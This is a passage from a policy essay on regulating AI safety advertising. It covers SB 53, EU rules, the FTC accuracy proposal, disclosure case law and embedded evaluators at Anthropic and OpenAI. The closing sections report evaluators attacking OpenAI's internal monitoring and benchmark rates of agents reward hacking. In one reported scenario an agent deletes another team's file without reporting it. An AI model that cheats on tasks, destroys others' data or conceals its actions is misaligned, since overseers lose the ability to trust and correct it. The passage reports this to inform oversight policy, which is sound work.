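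Requiring developers to test a claim before making it, without needing approval, would restrict speech less than requiring approval and would avoid the delay. The POM decision supports such a requirement for a company that has already deceived people. A legislature would need evidence that these claims commonly mislead people to apply the requirement to every developer, and so far there is little.

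### What AI law requires in late 2026

Several laws now cover what developers tell the public or regulators about safety, but they mostly prohibit false statements or require tests that the developer chooses.

| Law | What it requires | Must the developer compare? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No | In force since January 2026 |
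| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and truthful statements about them | No | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Testing and risk reduction for the most capable models | No | Duties began in August 2025, Commission enforcement in August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Tests of whether safeguards work, including under attack | Only to qualify for lighter duties | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
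| EU unfair-practices law | Evidence for factual claims when an authority asks | Only if the claim implies a comparison | In force |

SB 53 comes closest to regulating safety claims. It forbids developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them.

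The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Those kinds include help with biological weapons and a model escaping its developer's control. A promise to keep teenagers safe doesn't concern catastrophic risk in this sense, but a statement about how closely a developer watches its experimental agents might, if readers would connect it with disasters on that scale.

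SB 53 also exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. In one way the law is weaker than the reasonable-basis rule, which a company can break even with a true claim. Under SB 53, California has to show that the statement was false or misleading, and then answer any argument that it was reasonable.

SB 53's definitions contain an implicit baseline, since they exclude risk from information that a model provides if people can find it in much the same form somewhere other than another such model. A developer that calls its model's biological risk low may therefore be relying on a comparison with textbooks and search engines. The law doesn't require the developer to measure the difference. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model and describe the role of any outside evaluators,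 but they choose the tests.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring it close to SB 53. The RAISE Act gives developers less time than SB 53 to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require baseline comparisons either.

The EU AI Act requires more testing. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. The code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, calls for tests of how well their safeguards work under attack. Running the model with and without the safeguard is the easiest way to test this, but developers can choose their own method.

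The code does use one comparison explicitly. A developer can skip some steps, such as evaluation by outsiders, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already fully assessed. The developer establishes this partly by showing that the new model scores no higher on tests of the relevant capabilities. The comparison therefore addresses danger from capabilities more than whether a safeguard works. The detailed reports go to the Commission's AI Office, so they support an advertisement only if the developer publishes the results itself.

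For advertisements to consumers, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is more useful than any of the AI laws. Under it, national authorities and courts can require a company to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate, so the seller bears the burden of proof once asked. A separate directive covers advertising that identifies a competitor, even by implication. Such advertising must objectively compare relevant, verifiable features. A developer advertising in Europe that its chatbot is safer than a named rival's would therefore need a real comparison of the two.

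Since September 2026, the EU has barred companies from using a general term like "eco-friendly" unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for "safe" in AI advertising, but the EU hasn't adopted one.

### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

US federal policy has been moving in the other direction. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws. It also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides "state laws that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to agree.

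The FTC responded on 1 July 2026, more than three months late, with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which both of its commissioners approved. The proposal was open for comment until 31 July, and the FTC has said that the comments will help it write a final policy. In late August it was still a proposal, and DiResta was describing it as one. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency reads the existing law on deception, and courts would not have to follow it.

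The FTC's theory is that AI companies have led users to expect the most accurate and useful answers the technology allows, so a company deceives users if it secretly steers its model towards some other aim. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, lists the FTC's examples, including changing answers to promote an ideology, to respond to political or public pressure, or to avoid liability under a state law.

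A broad reading of this could cover safeguards, though the FTC probably doesn't intend it to. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent is pursuing an aim the user didn't ask for, and some developers tightened their protections after public pressure and lawsuits. But according to the law firm Spencer Fane, the proposal accepts that AI systems legitimately balance many goals at once. In *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), Arnold & Porter nevertheless expects companies to complain that key terms such as "accuracy" and "objectivity" are undefined and hard to apply to systems that also have to be safe.

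An open refusal carries little risk under this theory, because the user can see that the model has declined. A safeguard carries more risk if it makes the model's answers vaguer or less accurate without telling the user. The developer can protect itself by disclosing what the safeguard does, but the FTC wants such disclosures to be prominent enough to change what people expect, and a line in the terms of service isn't enough. The proposal therefore gives developers a reason to be open about their safeguards, but not to measure how well they work.

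The FTC accepts that models make mistakes and doesn't treat every false answer as deception, but Arnold & Porter notes that a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often its model makes things up. Misrepresenting a refusal rate or detection rate should be treated the same way, since it would be odd for the FTC to pursue a developer for understating its model's errors but not for overstating its safety.

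The proposal also has critics outside the industry. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. They want the FTC to withdraw the proposal and return to protecting consumers. Their objection is weaker against a rule on safety claims, because an official enforcing it would check a company's claim about its own product and would not have to decide which of the model's answers are true.

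Among state laws, the proposal mainly targets Colorado's revised AI Act of May 2026. The FTC argues that developers who might be liable for discriminatory results will alter their models' answers to protect themselves, and that federal law may override a state law that pushes them into deceiving users. SB 53 is a much less likely target because its ban on false statements doesn't force anyone to deceive. Arnold & Porter expects states to argue that transparency laws can coexist with truthful disclosure. The executive order directed officials drafting a national AI law not to override state protections for children, which would help a state that limited its rule to claims aimed at families.

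A state law requiring a baseline comparison before a developer makes a safety claim would be in a similar position to SB 53, because it would govern the developer's statements about its model, not the model's output. The FTC could reply that a poor result would push the developer to strengthen its safeguard and so change the model's answers, but the developer could instead drop the claim, as many soap makers did when the FDA asked them for proof.

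## Requiring a statement that no advantage has been shown

A regulator could let a developer with no baseline comparison keep its claim if it adds a statement that the evidence is missing, such as, for soap, "not shown to work better than plain soap". Lawyers call this compelled disclosure, a statement that the law makes a seller include with its product or advertisement. It restricts speech less than a ban does, so American courts often prefer it. But courts also protect sellers from having to print statements they dispute, and buyers often ignore or misread disclosures.

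### What the FDA told shoppers

The FDA has published this message itself, in *Skip the Antibacterial Soap; Use Plain Soap and Water*, which Esposito (2024) dates to 14 August 2024. The agency tells consumers there "isn't sufficient evidence" that antibacterial soaps prevent illness better than plain soap and water. Theresa Michele, an FDA official, adds that they might give people "a false sense of security".

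In remarks quoted by NewsChannel 5, Michele told people who use the soaps because they think they get more protection than from soap and water, "that's not correct". This is a stronger statement because it treats the belief as wrong, not just unproven. Members of the FDA's 2005 committee had come close to saying the same when, according to The Vindicator, they said that the washes reduce infections as well as soap and water do. If officials and experts move between "unproven" and "wrong" this easily, a one-line label will need careful wording.

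The FDA does not seem to have ever made sellers print any version of a statement that no advantage has been shown. Its procedure did include a category for such cases. In the draft stages of a review, the FDA puts an ingredient in Category III if the available data are too thin to show that it is safe and effective. In the final rule, it treats these ingredients the same way as those it has found unsafe or ineffective. Shoppers never see the category, and soap was still labeled "antibacterial" during the review, while the FDA described the gaps in the evidence in its notices.

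### Homeopathic remedies and dietary supplements

The closest American precedent is the labeling of homeopathic remedies, which contain tiny doses of substances that in larger doses cause symptoms like those of the illness. Many are so dilute that nobody can detect the original substance. From 1988 the FDA let companies sell them without showing that they work, but required each label to list at least one use. Companies therefore had to print claims that most of them couldn't support.

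The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Marketing Claims for OTC Homeopathic Drugs* (2016) describes how a company might advertise a homeopathic drug without evidence that it works and still not deceive people, at least for conditions that clear up by themselves. The advertising would have to effectively tell people that there is no scientific evidence that the product works and that the claims rest only on theories from the 1700s that most modern medical experts do not accept.

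The FTC considered several milder wordings and found none adequate. "Based on traditional homeopathic theories" could make a claim more credible to people who don't know what homeopathy is. "Not evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration" leaves open the possibility that good evidence exists. Even a plain statement that no scientific evidence supports the product probably needs to add that modern medicine doesn't accept it.

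The disclosure must be prominent and close to the claim, and may need to be part of it. The company must not undercut it with testimonials, and the FTC advises testing the advertisement, with its disclosure, on consumers. If people still think the company has more evidence than it does, the advertisement breaks the law despite the disclosure. The FTC suspected that many disclosures would fail this test, because it is contradictory to promise relief and also admit to having no evidence for it.

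The contradiction would be milder for antibacterial soap or an AI safeguard. "Kills bacteria" is true, and "not shown to prevent more illness than plain soap" corrects only what readers infer from it. But companies have little reason to print an embarrassing sentence if nobody checks, and the FTC said it had rarely challenged misleading homeopathic claims since 1972.

Dietary supplements carry a weaker disclaimer. Under a 1994 law, a label may describe certain effects on the body if it states in bold type, "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration", followed by a sentence denying that the product is intended to treat or prevent disease. FDA regulations require the disclaimer on every panel of the label with such a claim. The FDA announced in its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025) that it would stop enforcing this requirement,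 which it had "rarely, if ever" enforced, and would probably propose to remove it. Companies must still print the disclaimer somewhere on the label and link it to each claim, for example with an asterisk. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, the industry's main trade association, petitioned the FDA in May 2026 to settle the matter quickly by rule (CRN, 2026).

The supplement disclaimer describes what a regulator has done rather than what evidence exists, so a supplement with three good trials carries the same words as one with none. A line such as "no government agency has evaluated this chatbot" would have the same defect. It would be true and easy to defend in court, but it would not help a parent compare two chatbots.

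### When courts prefer a disclaimer to a ban

The leading case on this choice is *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Supplement marketers Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw wanted to print four health claims, including one that antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of certain cancers. The FDA allowed such claims only if experts were in "significant scientific agreement" that the evidence supported them, and it refused all four. It also refused to allow them with a disclaimer, because it doubted that consumers could tell preliminary claims from established ones.

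The court reversed this. The FDA's later account, *Consumer Health Information for Better Nutrition Initiative* (2003), summarises the holding that the agency may not reject a potentially misleading claim unless it reasonably determines that no disclaimer would remove the deception. The FDA had no consumer data to support such a finding. The court did not rule out an outright ban where the evidence against a claim outweighs the evidence for it, or is of better quality.

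After *Pearson*, the dispute shifted to the wording of disclaimers. In February 2001 a district court told the FDA to draft one or more "short, succinct, and accurate" disclaimers for one of the claims, and suggested that it finish within 60 days. The judge also proposed three versions for the agency to consider, according to an FDA letter. In December 2002 the same judge, in a separate case, interpreted *Pearson* to mean that a claim needs only "credible evidence", even if the weight of the evidence is against it. An agency that adopts disclaimers to avoid a dispute over banning claims may therefore still have to defend the wording of individual disclaimers.

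*Pearson* provides the best legal argument for the narrower remedy. If a state banned "our safeguards protect teenagers" because nobody had tested the claim, the developer would ask why a disclaimer wouldn't be enough, and the state would need data to support its answer. An important difference is that the FDA had not claimed the supplements threatened anyone's health or safety, as the D.C. Circuit repeated when the government sought a rehearing. A state could make that claim about a chatbot that depressed teenagers use.

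### Corrective statements for Listerine and cigarettes

Courts have also approved blunter statements, but only after a finding that a company had deceived people. Warner-Lambert had advertised since 1921 that its mouthwash Listerine helped against colds. In 1975 the FTC ordered it to state in its advertising that Listerine "will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity". The order applied until the company had spent about $10 million on Listerine advertising, its average yearly budget in the preceding period.

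The evidence resembled that in the soap case. Listerine did kill millions of bacteria in the mouth, but the FTC found that this had no medical significance for colds. Gargling with it could briefly soothe a sore throat, but so could warm water. In 1977 the appeals court in Washington upheld the order, except for an opening phrase, "Contrary to prior advertising", which it considered unnecessary.

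The tobacco case took much longer. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major cigarette companies had defrauded the public for decades, and ordered them to publish statements on five subjects, including addiction and the false belief that "light" cigarettes are safer. After years of appeals, mostly over wording, the companies began publishing the statements in newspapers and on television in November 2017.

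Corrective statements follow a tribunal's finding, made after hearing both sides, so they can say that a product "will not" do something. A general rule for AI advertising would apply before anyone had examined the product, so the statement it required would need more cautious wording.

### What the state can make a seller say

The Supreme Court set the easier test for compelled disclosure in *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let the state require the missing information. It held that a state may compel a seller to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and does not unduly burden the seller. A disclosure requirement that fails this test has to pass the stricter *Central Hudson*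 test.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed this exception. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell women that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned services the centres did not provide and because abortion was a controversial subject. According to Lawfare, companies can now argue that even a factual disclosure deserves less deference if its subject is controversial.

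The most important case for "not shown" wordings is the Ninth Circuit's *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), about glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer". In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and regulators in Europe, Canada, Japan and elsewhere concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer.

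California proposed one milder warning after another. The last left out the word "known" and reported both the cancer agency's classification and the opposing view. The judges rejected every version by two votes to one. Judge Callahan, writing for the majority, accepted that each sentence of the last version might be true, but held that together they still conveyed that glyphosate was unsafe and so elevated "one side of a legitimately unresolved scientific debate". The warning also mentioned "risk", although the cancer agency had found only a hazard, meaning that the chemical could cause cancer at some level of exposure. Judge Schroeder, dissenting, objected that the majority had judged the warning's overall message without examining whether its content was accurate.

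The same court had, however, earlier let stand a Berkeley rule requiring shops to give customers a notice about radiation from mobile phones, after checking the notice sentence by sentence. Callahan distinguished that case because Berkeley's notice only summarised what a federal agency already required manufacturers to disclose.

On this reasoning, "not shown to prevent more illness than plain soap" would be closer to the Berkeley notice than to the glyphosate warning, because it repeats the FDA's position. Manufacturers could still point to the studies in which antibacterial soap removed more bacteria. The dissent and several outside groups warned that companies might manufacture a scientific controversy to escape a disclosure rule. The majority conceded that the concern may have some validity but saw no sign of this tactic in the case before them.

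Soap makers would also object that a state can publicise its view without making companies do it. The majority suggested that California could do this for glyphosate on its own website or through an advertising campaign, and the FDA has done it with soap. A state that wanted the words on the bottle would have to show that its own advice doesn't reach people when they shop. That is probably true, but the state would still need evidence.

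### The first rulings on AI disclosure

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data that covers twelve topics, such as the data's sources and whether it includes personal information. The developer xAI sued to block the law. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March to suspend it while the case continues, as shown by extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

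Bernal found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, since it gives people information they can use to choose between models. He was inclined to call the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but leaned towards the Central Hudson test because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that such summaries are of little use to consumers. Consumer curiosity alone is generally not enough to justify compelling speech.

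xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The law's supporters argue for *Zauderer*, comparing the disclosures to ingredient labels, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), a privacy group. The state's own argument, reported in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), is that helping consumers compare models is "classic commercial speech". The court had not ruled by the middle of July. In April xAI also sued to block Colorado's AI Act on constitutional grounds, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) notes.

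A disclosure rule that applied only to developers who advertise a safety benefit would have one advantage over AB 2013, which applies to every covered developer, whatever it advertises. The narrower rule would be much closer to *Zauderer*, in which the state required an advertiser to add information missing from a misleading advertisement, and a developer could avoid the rule by leaving out the claim.

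The rule should also avoid asking developers for their views. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked much of a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as misinformation. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, explains that the court treated those definitions as protected opinion, which the state could compel only by satisfying strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard of review. A court could block a requirement to explain which political requests a chatbot ought to refuse for the same reason, but it probably would not block a requirement to disclose whether a test took place.

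### Three wordings for a chatbot

Suppose a developer advertises that its safeguards "help keep teens safe" but has never compared the chatbot with and without them. A regulator could require one of three statements.

The wording "No better than the same chatbot without its safeguards" is the easiest to reject. It means that the safeguards add nothing, which would be false for many safeguards, including Anthropic's classifiers. A state that made a developer print this without testing the safeguards would be forcing it to mislead its customers. The wording makes sense only as a corrective statement, after a tribunal has found that the product doesn't work.

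The statement "Not shown to be better than the same chatbot without its safeguards" is accurate when nobody has run an adequate test. But the word "shown" could cause the same difficulty as "known" in the glyphosate case. In the invented refusal test described earlier, a gain of 3 percentage points was statistically significant until the tester allowed for reworded prompts. The developer would say the test had shown an advantage, and the regulator would say it hadn't. A court could well decide that the statement takes one side of a scientific dispute. The regulator could reduce this risk by defining in advance what counts as showing an advantage, but customers wouldn't know the definition, just as they didn't know the legal meaning of "known".

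The wording "Not compared with the same chatbot without its safeguards" has the best chance in court. It describes the developer's own conduct, which the developer can hardly call controversial, and an inspector could check it against the company's records. But a developer that ran the comparison and got a bad result could remove the statement, since it would no longer be true, without disclosing the result.

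The loophole would close if the required statement read, "We have not published a test of this chatbot with and without its teen protections." The developer could then remove it only by publishing a result, good or bad. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a test, or developers would publish a trivial one.

None of these wordings deals with the surrogate problem by itself. A developer could publish a sound comparison of refusal rates, remove the statement, and leave parents believing that the comparison had measured harm to teenagers. If the advertisement promises less harm, the statement has to mention harm: "We have not measured whether teenagers come to less harm with these protections on."

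### Whether readers notice and understand

The research on similar statements is mostly discouraging. Derby and Levy (2005) ran an experiment for the FDA, *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts of Health Claims*, in which shoppers saw food labels with differently worded disclaimers and had trouble judging the strength of the evidence from the wording. Letter grades conveyed the relative strength of the evidence better, but people tended to think the science was more certain when a claim was graded B than when it had no grade. They apparently took the grade as a mark of approval. A statement that tests are missing could similarly increase confidence in a developer's claim if it makes the developer look unusually honest.

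The Listerine corrective campaign offers the best evidence on how well a blunt statement works when it is repeated for a long time. *Marketing's "Scarlet Letter"* (Wilkie, McNeill and Mazis, 1984) reviews the results. During the campaign, people used about 40 percent less mouthwash against colds and sore throats. But 57 percent of Listerine users still rated effectiveness against them as a key reason for choosing a mouthwash, compared with 15 percent of users of the rival brand Scope. Scope users are an imperfect baseline, since people who wanted a cold remedy had presumably chosen Listerine. Even so, a year's worth of corrections left much of the belief that decades of advertising had built.

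Many people never see the statement. In a 2018 national survey, about 41 percent of American adults reported having seen the cigarette companies' court-ordered statements, which had begun to run in newspapers and on prime-time television (Chido-Amajuoyi et al., 2019). Fewer people will probably notice an asterisk below an advertisement in a phone app.

Too many warnings can also make people ignore all of them. Judge Friedland, who dissented in part from the Berkeley ruling, compared warnings about minor risks to "crying wolf". If every AI advertisement carried the same sentence about missing tests, users would soon ignore it, as they do cookie notices.

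None of this research concerned AI, but a regulator could find out fairly cheaply how parents read such a line. The FTC (2016) commissioned consumer research on homeopathic advertising, which its staff described in a report released with the policy. For a chatbot, researchers could randomly assign parents to five groups. One would see the advertisement with no safety claim, one would see it with the claim alone, and three would each see it with the claim and a different disclosure. Everyone would answer the same question: has the company shown that teenagers are safer with these protections than without them? If half of the parents who see the claim alone answer yes, a study with about 390 parents per group, or 1,950 in all, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a disclosure that lowers the figure to 40 percent. Researchers would need the first group because some parents will assume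 the company has proof regardless of what is in the advertisement.

### Disclosure or a ban

Even a disclosure that passed this test might leave most of the problem unsolved. If 10,000 parents saw the advertisement and the disclosure lowered the share who held the mistaken belief from 50 to 40 percent, 4,000 would still hold it, down from 5,000. A ban on the claim would do more for those 4,000. It would also keep developers whose safeguards work from saying so until they had tested them properly, and in the United States it would probably have to satisfy *Pearson*.

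Disclosure could help indirectly by pressuring companies to test their claims or drop them, since no marketing department wants to print "we have not measured whether this works" beside its main selling point. But the statement has to be conspicuous and has to distinguish companies that have tested from those that haven't. The disclaimer on dietary supplements does neither, and because a company that runs a good trial may still have to print it, the disclaimer gives companies no reason to run one.

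The choice between a disclosure and a ban should depend mainly on how much harm could result if a reader is misled. Someone who wrongly believes that a safeguard blocks more rude jokes loses very little, so a disclosure is enough. A parent who wrongly believes that a chatbot will protect a suicidal child may stop watching for trouble, and a disclosure that most readers miss would do little to prevent that. Banning such claims until the developer has evidence is easier to justify, and survey results like those above would give a regulator the data that the FDA lacked in *Pearson*. A ban is also better when a sound test has found no benefit, because "not shown" would then understate what is known.

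Disclosure is most useful while a question is still open, as it was throughout the FDA's review of soap. A statement on the bottle from 1994 would have required new labels and given shoppers information the agency already had, though it is unclear whether drug law would have let the FDA require it. For AI, the statement would have to change as quickly as the products do. The FDA's 2003 task force worried that if the agency wrote each approved claim into a regulation, outdated claims would stay on labels until it finished amending the regulation. A rule for AI should therefore specify when the statement is required and let the developer remove it on the day it publishes a result for the model it is selling.

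## Setting the terms: which claims, who tests, what is published

A ban or disclosure rule for AI safety claims has to specify which statements it covers, what evidence each one needs and when that evidence goes out of date. These details can matter more than the principle. For example, the FDA asked all soap makers for proof, then let three ingredients stay on sale under renewable one-year deferrals.

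### Advertisements, system cards and research papers

A rule could cover only advertisements, or also the system cards and research papers their numbers come from. The case for the wider rule is that business customers read system cards before they buy, and journalists repeat the figures. Under the narrower rule, a developer could also put its boldest claim in a technical report and let the press publicize it.

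The wider rule would probably lead developers to publish less. California's SB 53 lets them choose their own tests, so they could leave out most of the figures that outsiders now rely on. Anthropic's papers on its classifiers include several comparisons that make the system look less impressive, and lawyers who had to defend every number would be tempted to cut them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are already too vague to verify or disprove, and that the field mainly needs far more concrete evidence. A rule that made precise statements risky would discourage developers from providing such evidence.

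The better dividing line is how the developer uses a statement. A refusal rate in a system card would fall outside the rule, though the ordinary duty not to mislead would still apply. The rule would cover the same rate once the developer put it on a product page, in a sales presentation or in a post aimed at customers. A press release about a research paper would count as promotion if it recommended a product on sale. Some cases, such as an executive's answer to a reporter, would still be hard to classify, and a regulator could reasonably leave those to existing law.

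The rule also has to cover claims without numbers. If only numerical claims needed evidence, developers would replace "refuses 91 percent" with "industry-leading protection", and readers would know less.

### Matching the evidence to the promise

The evidence should depend on what the advertisement promises.

| Promise | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A feature | "Protections are on by default" | Inspection of the product as sold |
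| A rate | "Refuses 91 percent of harmful requests" | Benchmark comparison with and without the safeguard |
| An advantage over rivals | "Safer than other chatbots" | The same test on each product, as customers get it |
| Less harm | "Keeps teens safer" | Outcome trial or a comparison of similar quality |

Developers would object to the last row, as soap makers did, because outcome trials are large and slow. Suppose that 1 teenage user in 1,000 suffers a serious harm each year and a safeguard halves that rate (both numbers are invented). A trial would need about 47,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No soap maker could have followed that many households, but a chatbot company with millions of users could reach that number by giving some users the safeguard before others. Finding out about harm that happens away from the screen is harder.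 A developer that can't measure that harm can still advertise the refusal rate if it states that nobody has measured the effect on harm.

For some dangers, a safeguard's effect can't be measured directly. Nobody can count the biological attacks that a safeguard prevented, for example. The nearest substitute is a trial with harmless stand-in tasks, and a developer that has run one should advertise what it measured, such as fewer novices completing a laboratory procedure.

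### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone also has to run or check these tests. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

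A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out many of their terms.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and its use of them | Employee-like access; METR publishes, and Anthropic can redact |
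| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); a test of monitors may follow | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; public report, but nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
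| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; also publishes some findings |

OpenAI's terms disappointed many safety researchers because Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*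 acknowledges that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

The access an evaluator needs depends on the advertised claim. To check a refusal rate, an evaluator needs the product as customers get it and the same model with the safeguard off. The company's Slack messages would add little. To check a claim about monitoring, the evaluator needs to know where the monitor runs and what staff do with its alerts, and employees often know this better than the documents show. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues similarly that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, and that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began earlier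 in development.

Transluce's publication terms, which ban publishing results about internal models, show the same difference. The ban wouldn't harm a check on a product that anyone can buy. But it would prevent a public check of a company's claim to keep its experimental models under constant oversight, a claim California alleges OpenAI made. OpenAI's board committee on safety and security will receive Transluce's full findings, but customers won't.

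### Redactions and disagreements

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of its first reports from inside Anthropic, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

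METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's response to a report Anthropic published in August, accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Without the right to publish, METR could have raised this only in private.

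Apollo's terms are more explicit about redactions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

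For research into a company's hidden risks, this may be the best arrangement available, since the alternative is often no access at all. An advertisement is different because the developer has chosen to make the claim. The developer should be free to redact trade secrets, but not the baseline, the sample size or the result. If it considers those numbers too sensitive to publish, it can choose not to advertise the claim.

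### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic lists independence among its requirements for evaluators, who should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models and test their safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

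Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees. Its more serious conflict of interest is that it benefits when people think Claude is safe, because it relies on Claude for its own work and helps clients adopt AI.

METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, which is being paid by the developer they evaluate. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it doesn't need a developer's money. Transluce is also working without a fee, while OpenAI supplies the computing and equipment. But both evaluators need a developer's permission to do their work. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they get more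 access, and an evaluator that wants access again has some reason to be tactful. Transluce has promised to report which requests OpenAI declined, which partly addresses this problem.

A regulator could weaken both kinds of dependence by charging a fee to every developer that advertises a safety claim and choosing the evaluator itself. The evaluator would then not depend on the company it examines for income or its next assignment. The main objection is that too few people are qualified to check every claim. The rule could therefore let developers run their own tests for most claims, have outsiders repeat a random sample of those tests, and require an outside test in advance only for claims about children or serious physical harm. Even a small outside check can find problems. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation,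 had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Some comparisons don't need a developer's permission. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models, and Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. The tracker is useful because most public safety data come from the developers' own tests, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out.

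The result that received the most attention was on reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

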